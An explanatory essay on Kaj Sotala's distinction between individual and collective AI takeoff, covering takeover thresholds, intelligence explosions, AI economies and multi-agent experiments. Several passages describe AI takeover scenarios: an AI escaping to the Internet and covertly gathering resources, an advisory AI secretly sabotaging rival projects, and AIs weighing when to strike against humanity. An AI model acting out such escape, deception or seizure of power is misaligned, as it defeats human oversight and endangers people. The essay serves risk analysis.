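# Sotala's distinction between individual and collective AI takeover

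## What distinction did Sotala draw?

In an AI takeover, AIs rather than people come to control the decisions that shape humanity's future. Most writing on the subject deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most of the kinds of intellectual work that people do. For years, most of this writing described the same scenario. A research group builds an AGI, which becomes superintelligent (far better than the best human minds at practically everything), escapes from its creators and takes over the world.

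Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, accepted in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) that this could happen, but thought that a field focused on one scenario would miss the others. In blog posts from 2016 onwards and in a book chapter, Sotala collected other ways AIs might overpower humanity. "Takeoff" usually means the period in which AI goes from roughly human capability to far beyond it. Sotala distinguished individual takeoff, in which one AI system becomes vastly more capable, from collective takeoff, in which many AIs trade and share knowledge until the community as a whole has outgrown humanity, although no single AI becomes strong enough to overpower humanity alone.

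### One chain of events or several routes

The standard story of AI takeover depends on a series of steps, and a sceptic can dispute any of them. The AI has to be clever enough to escape confinement, become powerful enough to take over the world, and do this before anybody notices. Sotala reported roughly this objection in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016). Two years later, Sotala granted that the critics had a point, since such a specific scenario carries "lots of burdensome details".

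Barrett and Baum (2017) wrote out such a chain in full in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. Their model is a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace how smaller events combine into a failure. Catastrophe follows only if six conditions near the top of the tree all hold. Superintelligence through self-improvement must be possible, and somebody must build an AI capable of it. Containment must fail. The designers must fail to give the AI safe goals, the AI must not arrive at safe goals by itself, and nothing must deter it from acting on its unsafe ones. Barrett and Baum chose this type of scenario deliberately and acknowledged that others might also do great harm. Michaël Trazzi compared Sotala's chapter with this model in *Book review: AI Safety and Security* (2018), his review of the whole volume in which the chapter appears.

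Sotala answers the complaint by arguing that AI risk is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several routes is enough to cause disaster. A conjunctive risk requires several conditions to hold at once. The difference matters for prevention because, as Sotala put it in 2016, blocking one pathway is not enough if the others stay open. Both labels are simplifications, since real disasters usually mix the two patterns, as the EA Forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* points out. Even Barrett and Baum's tree branches into alternatives lower down, where the first self-improving AI may be either a novel design or an emulation of a human brain.

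In a comment on the LessWrong copy of the 2018 summary, a reader asked whether the argument was meant to win over the critics or to help people choose safeguards, adding that some safeguards might fail against a superintelligence but still work against a "dumb" AI. Sotala replied that it was meant to do both.

### From the 2015 survey to the 2018 chapter

Much of the material predates the distinction. In their 2015 survey of the field, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy gave two reasons to expect danger. People might hand over more and more work to AIs, and decisions along with it, or AIs might suddenly become far more numerous or more intelligent.

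In April 2016 Sotala reworked parts of the survey into a series of blog posts, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*. The first post described four ways AIs could gain a decisive advantage over humanity, three sudden and one gradual. Collective takeoff was not yet among them. The second post covered how an AI might come to act autonomously. On 15 April, in *AI risk model* (2016), Sotala wrote that the earlier posts had basically assumed a single AI, and addressed the number of AIs separately.

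Sotala contrasted individual and collective takeoff in a January 2017 blog post, *Disjunctive AI scenarios: Individual or collective takeoff?*, which was linked from LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI risk. The post started from a book by Magnus Vinding, who doubted, as J Storrs Hall had earlier, that a single AI could outpace the rest of the economy.

Sotala presented the chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* at a research programme on existential risk in Gothenburg in September and October 2017, according to *An essential collection on AI safety and security* by Häggström (2018), who co-organised the programme. The summary followed on 12 February 2018, and the book, Yampolskiy's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security*, came out that summer. Sotala's chapter is number 22 of 28, on pages 315 to 338. The copyright year is 2018, though some references cite the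 chapter as Sotala (2019).

### How much power is enough

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term decisive strategic advantage (DSA) for a lead, in technology and otherwise, large enough to achieve "complete world domination". People who argue that AI is dangerous often try to show that an AI could obtain a DSA. Sotala objects that they don't need to show this much. Suppose an AI launches an attack to destroy human civilization, and the attack succeeds but also destroys the AI. The AI has not dominated the world, so by Bostrom's definition it had no DSA, yet the result is a catastrophe.

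Sotala therefore added a second, lower level, the major strategic advantage (MSA), which is enough power to threaten humanity with a catastrophe. Catastrophe here means grave harm to people across the world, with at least ten million deaths, a threshold Sotala and Yampolskiy had already used in 2015. The lower level also matters because a catastrophe that humanity survives may still weaken its institutions and make long-term planning harder. Sotala suggests that a second AI project could then go out of control with even worse results.

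With this lower threshold, an AI need not be superintelligent. Sotala uses the term "crucial capability" for a single skill that could make an AI dangerous without general superiority, such as social manipulation, cyberwarfare or biological warfare. How good the AI must be at the skill depends on the world's defences. For example, skill at designing pathogens is less of a threat where defences against them are strong. At the extreme, the skill need not be superhuman, since any person with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence. The chapter's abstract places crucial capabilities anywhere "from near-term 'narrow AI' to full-blown superintelligence", where narrow AI is a system built for one kind of task.

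### Individual takeoff and its three routes

Individual takeoff has three variants, which Sotala and Yampolskiy sorted in their 2015 survey by what changes: hardware quantity, hardware quality, or software quality.

A hardware overhang builds up when computers improve faster than AI software, leaving the world with plenty of machines that could run an AGI but no AGI program. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that the hardware was already close. Estimates of the human brain's capacity ranged from 10¹⁴ operations per second (Hans Moravec) to 10¹⁷ (Bostrom), and in November 2012 the fastest supercomputer reached 10¹⁶ floating-point operations per second, a related but not directly comparable unit. If somebody then finds the right algorithm, the program can soon run in thousands or millions of copies, because the computers are cheap and already in place. The copies might think much faster than humans,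 and each later improvement can spread to all of them.

In a speed explosion, machines design faster machines. An AGI that thinks at human pace develops hardware that lets it think faster, so each new generation takes less time to develop. If the first generation took two years and each later one took half as long as the one before, any number of generations would fit into four years. Physical limits would eventually end the process, but by then AIs might do most tasks far faster than people. As long as making better chips depends on human labour, humans limit the pace, so a rapid explosion requires that machines already do a large share of the factory work.

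In an intelligence explosion, an AGI works out how to build a qualitatively smarter AGI, which uses its greater intelligence to build a still smarter one. Sotala and Yampolskiy take the argument for this from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Natural selection improved human intelligence, but its core process has hardly changed, and people cannot rewrite the algorithms in their own heads. A mind that could edit itself could also improve the process of improvement. The argument depends on the AI being able to make changes that considerably speed up its further improvement.

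Observers may think the early part of such a process is harmless and manageable. Suppose that the human share of the research sets the pace. If AIs take over half of the research, progress at most doubles in speed. If they take over 99 per cent, it becomes about a hundred times as fast as at the start. The three variants can also reinforce one another. For instance, an overhang can supply the computing power for a speed explosion, and the faster machines can then speed up the search for better software.

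Sotala classifies all three as individual takeoff, which is slightly odd for the overhang because it may produce millions of AIs. The label makes sense if it refers to the source of their power, which is a single advance in a single program. The copies don't need to trade with each other or share knowledge.

In a collective takeoff, the AIs at first benefit most from trading with humans. As their number grows, they trade and share insights mainly with each other, because other AIs think and respond as fast as they do. The AI community then becomes able to do everything humans can, and its members may together gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) that none could have gained alone.

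Sotala and Yampolskiy had already mentioned this possibility, which they credited to Hall, in their discussion of the intelligence explosion. The 2017 post presented it as an alternative. Sotala claimed only that such a scenario "may plausibly exist", and added that it might look no different from the traditional story, depending on how long the community took to grow.

### Source of capability and number of AIs

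The 2018 summary contains a table of the alternatives that the chapter explores. In slightly condensed form it is as follows.

| Question | Alternatives |
|---|---|
| Level of strategic advantage | Decisive; major |
| Capability threshold for non-cooperation | Anywhere from very low to very high |
| Source of capability | Individual takeoff (through a hardware overhang, a speed explosion or an intelligence explosion); collective takeoff; gradual shift in power; crucial capabilities (social manipulation, cyberwarfare, biowarfare or others) |
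| Way to autonomy | Escape (by social manipulation or through a technical weakness); voluntary release (for economic, criminal or ethical reasons, from desperation, or from confidence in the AI's values or in its lack of capability); confined but effectively in control |
| Number of AIs | Single; multiple |

The second row covers how capable an AI must be before it turns against the people it has been working with, which depends on the AI's goals and its rivals. Three of the five rows correspond to the three posts of April 2016. The other two, on the level of advantage and the threshold, are additions.

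A scenario combines one entry from each row. The entries within a row are alternatives, but every row is needed, because an AI must have both some source of capability and some way to act on it.

The phrase "individual or collective takeover" conflates two rows of Sotala's table. Individual and collective takeoff are two of the four entries in the row on the source of capability, while the number of AIs has its own row. The two are easy to confuse because the best-known case, which Sotala calls "the classic takeover", involves both an individual takeoff and a single AI. In that scenario, an AI becomes better at AI design than its programmers and undergoes an intelligence explosion. It then escapes to the Internet, secretly gathers influence and resources, and strikes.

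"Is humanity feeling lucky?" also involves a single AI, but no takeoff of either kind. Google lets an advisory AI guide its decisions about products and strategy. The advice is good, so Google grows more powerful, and under the AI's influence it begins to take questionable steps that society is too weak to stop. Code from the AI, too obscure for people to understand, secretly sabotages rival AI projects until Google is the dominant power in the world. Sotala classes the source of capability here as a crucial capability, and the AI as confined but effectively in control. The second 2016 post helps explain how a confined AI could gain such control. Once an AI has a record of being right, few people have the time or the confidence to check its advice. Sotala adds, following Bostrom and Yudkowsky, that officials already follow procedures to the letter to avoid blame, and an AI's recommendation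 would protect them even better.

"The gradual takeover" involves many AIs but is not a collective takeoff. Corporations, governments and individuals hand over functions to AI systems, which are narrow at first. Upgrades bring some of these systems to general intelligence, and they gradually come to make all the decisions. People know this is risky, but too much depends on the systems, which are also profitable and good at giving people what they want. Sotala classifies this as a gradual shift in power, with multiple AIs that their owners released for economic reasons. The level of advantage is only "major", which is surprisingly modest for AIs that decide everything, perhaps because people could still take the functions back, though doing so would cause terrible harm.

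The AIs in this story hold their position because of what people gave them. They need not trade with one another, and their combined abilities need not outgrow humanity's, as they do by definition in a collective takeoff. The chapter treats the two under separate headings, with collective takeoff as a way to a DSA and the gradual shift as a way to either a DSA or an MSA. One can still lead to the other, since Sotala had observed in 2016 that an AI that gained power gradually might later find a way to make itself far more powerful. None of the summary's four example scenarios, the fourth of which is "the wars of the desperate AIs", involves a collective takeoff.

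## How could AIs together gain power that none has alone?

Sotala argued for collective takeoff mainly in the January 2017 post and gave it only a few paragraphs in the later chapter. Most of the reasoning comes from Vinding, who explained why a lone AI would depend on the economy around it, and from Hall, who explained why AIs might later form an economy of their own.

### Why a lone AI would trade

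Vinding's 2016 book *Reflections on Intelligence* starts with what people mean by "intelligence". The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected 70 definitions and concluded that most came down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Achieving goals takes tools, a word Sotala uses broadly in outlining the book. Tools include brain processes such as face recognition, body parts such as vocal cords, physical devices, and the language and ideas that people take from those around them. The economy is also a tool, because it lets almost anyone order a pencil or a laptop, which nobody could make alone.

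On this view, a single mind accounts for little of what humans can do. Vinding remarks that a tribe of thirty humans and a tribe of thirty chimpanzees "rule the Earth about equally little". Humans have a greater capacity to accumulate information, especially through language, but it took millions of them cooperating to turn that capacity into mathematics and moon landings. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) adds that most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees opened late. Early humans presumably had the potential to learn modern science, but no culture could yet teach it to them.

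An AI that only matched one human being could therefore achieve very little. An AI that wanted to destroy humanity would first need to be about as capable as human society, and the easiest way to get there is to cooperate with society and use its resources peacefully.

An opponent could use the comparison with chimpanzees against Vinding. Only humans can learn from a library, so a modest difference between individual brains determined which species would have a civilization. Another such difference might separate AIs from humans. Vinding answers that the step from no science to some science can happen only once, and that later improvements will be smaller by comparison.

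Vinding also denies that self-improvement would free an AI from its dependence on others. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* borrows an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel designs its chips on computers, and better chips make the next round of design faster, yet Intel's growth slowed as the company got bigger. Vinding argues that if a million times as many agents suddenly started working on software, hardware production and energy would soon become the bottlenecks.

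The economist Robin Hanson had made a similar case in 2008, in blog posts republished in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that keeps improving its own tools in secret until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. The closest real attempt Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart's laboratory, which demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing in 1968. Engelbart foresaw much of modern computing, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

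Yudkowsky attributed the difference largely to "recursivity", meaning how fast a competitor's output feeds back into its own improvement. He argued that human brains had enough of it to take over the world, while Engelbart's team did not. The history of companies can't settle this disagreement, because no company has ever been able to redesign its employees' brains.

### Why AIs would come to prefer each other

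According to Sotala, Hall argues in "Engineering Utopia" that an AI does best to specialise in what it is good at and trade for everything else. Hall's reason is that while the AI improves its own software, perhaps by developing better models of cognition, the rest of the economy is developing better models too.

A digital mind would at first buy from humans, but the difference in speed would push it to trade with other digital minds instead. In Sotala's example, a digital mind thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person. If it hires a human for a job that takes an hour, it experiences a wait of 1,000 hours, or about 42 days. A digital colleague that thinks at the same speed can do the work in 3.6 seconds, which feels like an hour to both of them.

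This argument works only if an AI loses a lot by waiting. In ordinary trade, it can make sense to hire somebody slower because it frees the faster party for other work. An AI with plenty else to do loses little by sending a routine job to a person and collecting the result 42 subjective days later, unless everything else has to wait for that result. AIs would therefore probably stop using humans first in work such as research, where each step depends on the one before.

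Hall suggested that the AI economy might grow from 30,000 human equivalents to about 5 billion in a decade. At that rate it would double roughly every seven months, while the world economy, growing at about 3 per cent a year, takes more than twenty years to double. One more doubling would bring the AI economy to 10 billion human equivalents, well above today's human population. Sotala quotes these figures without deriving them, as a scenario of how fast Hall thought the process could go rather than a forecast.

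Hall did not believe that people could supervise such a community in real time. Its behavior would depend on its members' ideas, and once the AIs were networked, a "cultural revolution" could spread through them worldwide in minutes, even at 2008 communication speeds. If so, years of peaceful trade would be weak evidence of how the community would behave next.

Sotala concludes that such a community may come to "have little use for humans". That alone would not be a takeover, since the AIs might leave people alone. They would cause harm only if they also wanted something that conflicts with human interests and nothing held them back. Sotala has elsewhere doubted that the law would restrain them for long, because AIs with enough power could change it, and because people already agree to legal deals that work against their own interests.

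### Objections to the argument

Vinding thinks AIs would need people for a long time, because most of what people do in the economy is not written down. Tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot spell out, ranges from turning the right knobs on an oil rig to reading a face. People acquire it by trial and error, and a newcomer cannot deduce it from a few principles.

Sotala found this compelling but thought that progress in AI had already weakened it. Tacit knowledge is essentially pattern recognition, which AI was rapidly getting good at. Computers already outperformed humans at recognising faces. A system from the AI company DeepMind improved power usage efficiency by another 15 per cent at Google's data centres, where engineers had long worked to save power. By one rule of thumb, such systems needed at least 10 million labelled examples to match humans, but Sotala expected each success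 to fund more data collection. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had said that the company might ask Google for extra sensors where its system lacked information.

Sotala also expected businesses to reorganise around AI, which would make some of the old know-how useless. In Amazon's warehouses, an algorithm decides where the goods go, in an order that makes little sense to humans, and tells the workers where to walk. An AI that takes over such a warehouse doesn't have to learn how an experienced storekeeper would have arranged it. However, Sotala assumed this process would have several decades to run before AGI arrived. The sooner AGI comes, the more of the economy will still depend on people's unwritten knowledge.

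In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 240 freelance projects that human professionals had already completed, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work and whether it was at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues had considered detailed checklists for each project, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards, a good example of tacit knowledge.

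In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 per cent, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026). Some of the rise may be due to changes in the agents' budgets and supporting software rather than in the models. Even so, the gain is large for about eight months, and it counts in favour of Sotala's view.

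It does so only for remote work. The index leaves out physical labour and projects that require dealing with other people. Mazeika and colleagues also made sure that the brief and files for each project contained enough information to complete it. But briefs leave out much of what Vinding had in mind, such as the habits of a particular organisation, so the index has no bearing on that part of the dispute.

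Vadim Kosoy, commenting under Sotala's post, objected that a society's abilities grow much more slowly than its size, because its members can exchange only limited information and coordination takes effort. A single AGI might therefore be much more intelligent than humanity as a whole, and it would start with all the knowledge humanity has accumulated. It might still cooperate for a while, perhaps even become a popular political leader, until it had prepared something better. Kosoy added that nobody knows how intelligence scales, so the first superhuman AGIs might instead be weaker than human society.

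If Kosoy is right about scaling, individual takeoff becomes more likely, but collective takeoff remains possible, which is all Sotala had claimed. Hall's AIs would also suffer less from the limits Kosoy describes, because they could exchange information far faster than people can. At some point, though, it becomes unclear whether AIs linked that closely are still a group.

The third objection is that manufacturing is slow. Sotala had conceded in passing that the speed advantage applies only to mental work, and that an AI that wanted something manufactured "might as well order something from the humans". Another commenter thought this was one of the best arguments against a sudden takeoff and asked whether the post had dealt with it. Slow manufacturing and transport would at least rule out a takeoff within minutes or days, and might stretch one over several decades if progress depended heavily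 on physical experiments.

The post does not answer this objection. Sotala had suggested in 2016 that machines might already do most of the work of making hardware by the time general AI exists. That would address the need for human workers, but a fully automated factory still takes time to build, and ships take time to cross an ocean. The objection is weaker against Hall's scenario, which runs over ten years. The only change that takes minutes in it is a change of ideas, which doesn't require building anything. Still, 5 billion human equivalents need computers and electricity. Unless better software reduces that need enormously, Hall's seven-month doubling requires industry to expand far faster than it ever has.

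### Handing power over step by step

The gradual shift in power starts with ordinary automation, which Sotala attributed to cost, efficiency and quality. A machine may cost less than a salary, work longer hours and make fewer errors. AI at the time often had to be redesigned for each new task, so the tasks left to people were increasingly those that require flexibility. As these tasks make up more of the economy, the reward for building an AI that can do them grows, and so does the temptation to put it in charge.

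Sotala's chapter extends this to management. An AI built to run a particular business could take in more information than any board and would not waste effort on office politics. Owners might expand the powers of an existing system or bring in a new one that can do work that previously required people.

Armed forces have further reasons to make weapons more autonomous, several of which Sotala took from a 2016 article by Robert Sparrow. Remote-controlled drones need a communications link, which an enemy can jam and a submarine cannot maintain while hiding. Air combat already strains the human nervous system, and bored operators cause accidents. According to the chapter, the US military wanted to move its operators from "in the loop", where a person must order each attack, to "on the loop", where a person watches and can step in. With some missile defences, that person has only seconds to overrule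 the computer.

Rivalry makes all this harder to resist. Sotala warned of a "race to the bottom of human control", in which companies or states give their AIs more autonomy to get ahead of competitors, much as governments cut taxes to attract business. This can happen even if no participant wants the final result, as long as each fears that being more cautious would mean losing to a less cautious competitor.

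Sotala acknowledged that the danger of malfunctions might slow this down by deterring large, established companies, but start-ups have less to lose and more to gain. As evidence that firms will take the risk, he cited automated trading, where companies trusted software with enormous sums even though it could lose them quickly. In 2012 a software glitch cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million. One accident is weak evidence about companies in general, and it may have made others more careful. But Knight Capital was risking its own money, and a company has even less reason to hold back if its AI's failure would mostly hurt outsiders.

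The law may allow a company to operate without a human in charge. Sotala cites a scheme from the legal scholar Shawn Bayern in which someone in the United States registers a limited liability company, signs an agreement that the company will act as an AI determines, and then withdraws. Some other countries forbid companies without owners, but a ring of companies that own each other can largely get around this. Sotala imagines an entrepreneur who sets up several such AIs, each with a little money, and waits to see which prosper. The entrepreneur risks only the initial stake, and any success puts pressure on older companies to copy the model.

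80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, an interview with a researcher on advanced AI, describes how this competition might end. In this scenario, companies run entirely by AIs are faster and cheaper than those that rely on people for decisions, and gradually drive them out of business. Billions of robots do the physical work. The gradual shift and Hall's scenario could then merge, since AI-run companies that bought mainly from one another would already be an AI economy.

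### A more hopeful reading

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), all members of a research team at Google, start from much the same premise as Vinding in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They consider the idea of a single mind bootstrapping itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong", and argue that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new form of social organisation. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy, so that the system was in that sense more intelligent than the scribe.

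They find the same pattern inside today's reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models often produce something like a debate, in which different voices question and correct each other. This tendency grew when training rewarded only correct answers. When the researchers deliberately strengthened it, the models became better at hard problems.

Hall concluded from the social nature of intelligence that people would lose track of what AIs were doing, while Evans and colleagues conclude from the same idea that people should build institutions for AIs. A courtroom works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are clear, whoever fills them, and AI agents could have similar roles. Governments would use their own AIs to check companies' AIs. For example, a labour department's AI might audit an employer's hiring algorithm. Humans would "remain in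 the loop" throughout.

It is less clear why people would keep their roles in these institutions. Evans and colleagues themselves expect human regulators with spreadsheets to be helpless against colluding trading systems, which is close to Hall's view of human oversight. They don't discuss the difference in speed between people and AIs. If AIs do the checking because people are too slow, the same pressure applies to every other role people hold there.

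In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, a friendly reply to the essay, Holme doubts the premise. Holme argues that groups can also make their members more stupid, and takes the diminishing returns of academic science as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't scale well. Collective intelligence and collective stupidity may by now cancel out, in which case neither people nor societies of AI agents would get much further. Holme would rather stop arguing from analogies with human society, since AI may soon stop resembling it, and warns against trusting promises from people with a stake in the technology.

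The warning about analogies also applies to Hall, whose AI economy is a faster version of the human one. The Remote Labor Index fits poorly with the idea that progress has stalled. For the July test, the evaluators had a second agent inspect the first one's work as a demanding client would and send it back for correction. According to 新智元, the Center for AI Safety, which helped create the index, credited this arrangement with turning extra spending into better work. The arrangement involved only two agents, and the model was also new, but the second agent seems to have helped.

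## How many AIs would there be, and would they act together?

A collective takeoff requires many AIs that find it better to trade with each other than to fight. In April 2016, nine months before contrasting individual and collective takeoff, Sotala described three cases. In the first, only one AI matters for a long time because no other project is close behind. In the second, several AIs pursue shared goals, most likely because the same organisation built them all. In the third, their goals differ. This could happen if several developers succeeded at about the same time, or if one organisation built AIs for different purposes and didn't expect them to interfere with each other.

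### What decides the number

Sotala doubted that a single AI would remain the only one for long given fierce competition, but named conditions that would make this more likely. The breakthrough behind the AI might be so hard to guess that rivals take a long time to find it. AI might need more hardware than most developers can afford. Governments might let only authorised groups build AI, a restriction that would be easier to enforce if AI needed a lot of hardware, because few factories make the chips. A takeoff lasting only a few months would also favour a single AI, since competitors would have little time to respond.

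Successfully containing the first AIs, by contrast, gives other projects time to catch up, and each additional project is another chance for containment to fail. If each of ten projects independently had a 5 per cent chance of losing control of its AI (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would lose control would be about 40 per cent.

By late 2026 several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had models of similar strength. No secret insight had kept competitors out, and the cost of hardware had limited their number but still left several. This looks like Sotala's third case, although a lead of a few months might matter far more during a takeoff than it does now.

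There are also far fewer companies than AIs. Software is easy to duplicate, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out, so a developer can spread the cost of training one system over millions of copies. If the copies of each model had the same goals, the second and third cases would both hold, with several large teams competing.

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, doubt that such a balance would last. Unlike a human mind, which is tied to one brain, an AI can run as many copies of itself as the available hardware allows. An AI that started out slightly better could therefore gain more from each extra computer and from improving itself, until it dominated the others. But its rivals can copy and improve themselves too. The leader would extend its lead only if it improved faster than the others could imitate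 its gains, and so far the other companies have kept up.

A leader might also attack. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a first AI that attacks as soon as it can and a second that prepares its defence as soon as it can. Only one AI survives if the attack takes less time than the second AI's lag behind the first plus the time it needs to prepare its defence. For example, if an attack takes 30 days, a rival that is 5 days behind and needs 10 days to prepare will be ready, but one that is 60 days behind will not. They also consider a case in which the lag is probably months while attack and defence take days. With the probabilities they assume for illustration, a single survivor is at least 92 per cent likely.

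The length of the takeoff doesn't affect the result of this model because it is the same for both AIs. That seems to contradict Sotala, but a fast takeoff might also produce AIs that can attack within days, in which case even a short lag would be fatal.

### When several AIs count as one

Sotala argued that in the second case, if AIs share information so fully that several can process the same data at once, it is hard to say how they differ from one AI with many parts. Sotala doubted that this distinction would "cut reality at the joints" and thought it might be a question of degree. The distinction makes more sense if each AI has developed its own concepts and has to translate what it learns from the others. A footnote in the 2018 chapter adds that AIs may lack individuality in the human sense, especially if they communicate a lot relative to how much each computes by itself.

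*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives an invented example set in 2030. A phone assistant offers to speed up a user's home internet and creates seventeen copies of itself, which bring in models from other companies. Months later the FBI arrives, because some of these AIs had been routing traffic through a defence contractor's network. The original and its copies might count as one agent, because they started out identical, or as eighteen, because each had its own task and memory.

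Arbel and colleagues want to count agents by their goals, and explain why with the example of twins, Anna and Betty. Suppose Anna is punished whenever Betty misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, this will never deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if both twins are content as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to everything while Betty carries on, so the law has to treat them as one. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026), a theory of how AI populations grow, similarly counts a controller and its subagents as one unit when they act as one system.

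Copies of a model do not necessarily want the same outcome. Somebody who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend climbs it, and Arbel and colleagues note that an AI trained to be helpful might likewise want to do the helping itself. Two copies with that goal could compete for the same user.

Copies also don't automatically work well together. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 play a guessing game. Each copy proposed a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The copies could not communicate and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Reacting identically hurts the group in this game, because the total overshoots if all ten copies raise their guesses at once.

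With plain instructions, the copies showed little coordination towards the goal. When Riedl gave each a different persona, they settled into distinct roles. When Riedl also told them to think about what the others might do, their guesses began to complement each other. Differences between the copies thus helped them act as a unit. In earlier trials with groups of three to fifteen, each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8 per cent, which supports Kosoy's point that coordination gets harder as a group grows. The experiment did not test whether a group does better than a single agent.

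Whether a team of copies working on one task counts as one agent or several therefore depends on the criterion. The copies usually exchange written messages, a narrow channel compared with the computation inside each copy, and each builds up its own record of what it has seen. Both facts favour counting them separately. But by Arbel and colleagues' test, they are one agent if they all want the same outcome and don't care which of them brings it about.

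For takeover, shared goals seem the best criterion, because they determine whether the AIs would ever oppose each other. A commenter under Sotala's post made a similar point. Bandwidth and separate learning still matter indirectly, since AIs that learn separately and rarely exchange what they have learned may develop different goals.

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) suggests that measuring cognitive work instead of counting individuals could avoid the problem. Hall's "human equivalents" measure cognitive work, so the growth Hall imagined doesn't depend on how one counts AIs, though the label "collective" still does. If the 5 billion human equivalents were copies of one program with one goal, it would be hard to say that no single AI had become strong enough to overpower humanity.

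### Why a rival makes an AI act early

An AI that plans to turn against people would normally wait until it is likely to win. Sotala argued in 2018 that an AI with a competitor has a reason to act sooner, because the longer it prepares, the more likely the competitor is to move first.

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI has a 10 per cent chance of seizing power now and a 60 per cent chance after a year's preparation. With no competitor, it should wait. But if there is a 90 per cent chance that a rival will strike within the year and ruin its plans, waiting gives it only a 6 per cent chance of success (a tenth of 60 per cent), so it does better to act at once. Waiting is better only if the chance of the rival moving first is below about 83 per cent.

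That is a high threshold, so with these numbers an AI needs to be very worried before it acts. But the rival faces the same choice. If each AI knows that the other is worried, each has more reason to expect an attack, which can make both more worried. Sotala suggested that an AI might only want enough autonomy to defend itself against a takeover by a more powerful AI, rather than world domination.

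In "the wars of the desperate AIs", one of Sotala's four example scenarios, many developers build AIs that don't share human values and are not yet very capable. Many of these AIs suspect that some other prototype is stronger, and this rivalry makes even weak ones dangerous. They turn on humanity although they expect to fail, because they think their chances would be even worse if they waited. People eventually contain them, but some have crucial capabilities and do catastrophic damage first.

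The reasoning assumes that an AI's only options are to strike now or strike later. An AI that can get much of what it wants by working with people would be foolish to risk everything on a 10 per cent chance, unless it expects a rival to take away the gains from cooperation too. The AIs might also make a deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein exclude bargaining from their model by assumption, and Sotala's example leaves it out. Researchers can test whether AIs can make deals and keep them.

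### Experiments on groups of AI agents

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways groups of AIs can go wrong. AIs with the same goal may fail to coordinate, AIs with different goals may come into conflict, and AIs that ought to compete may collude. They list several conditions that make such failures more likely, such as private information, competitive selection and the difficulty of making credible commitments.

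In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied commitment with four games in which each player gains by being selfish but all do better if everybody cooperates. In their version of the best-known game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. They told six models to maximise their own points and tried every pairing, including copies of the same model. In single games, the newer models nearly always defected. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

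Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that make cooperation worthwhile. The table shows the average payoff on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Single game, nothing added | 7 |
| New partner each round, with the partner's record and the records of that partner's earlier partners | 23 |
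| New partner each round, with only the partner's own record | 32 |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 59 |
| A mediator that plays for those who delegate to it | 70 |
| Contracts with payments between players | 80 |

In another simulation, better-scoring models became more common over time. The payoff rose to 99 or 100 under repetition, mediation and contracts, but fell to 2 without any of these. The models' stated reasons for cooperating were mostly self-interested.

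These results fit Hall's picture of AIs that trade because they benefit from it, if they deal with the same partners repeatedly or can enforce agreements. An economy of constantly changing partners who know each other only by reputation would be much harder to sustain. At first, AIs might have to rely on human courts to enforce their contracts, which would give people some leverage over them.

Other studies report different results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls language models "surprisingly cooperative" in the Prisoner's Dilemma and describes three that cooperated at least as much as a typical human player. The difference may come from the models' age, given how GPT-4o behaved, or from Tewolde and colleagues' instruction to maximise points. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), copies of the same model played together repeatedly and could see between 0 and 80 previous rounds.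 Across seven models and four games, the models tended to cooperate less when they could see more rounds. Tewolde and colleagues found no such effect in repeated games, but they varied the memory only between two and four rounds.

Conflict can also arise in military scenarios. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which tests models in simulated nuclear crises, cites an earlier comparison of models with national security experts in a US–China crisis scenario. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended strongly on how the scenario was framed.

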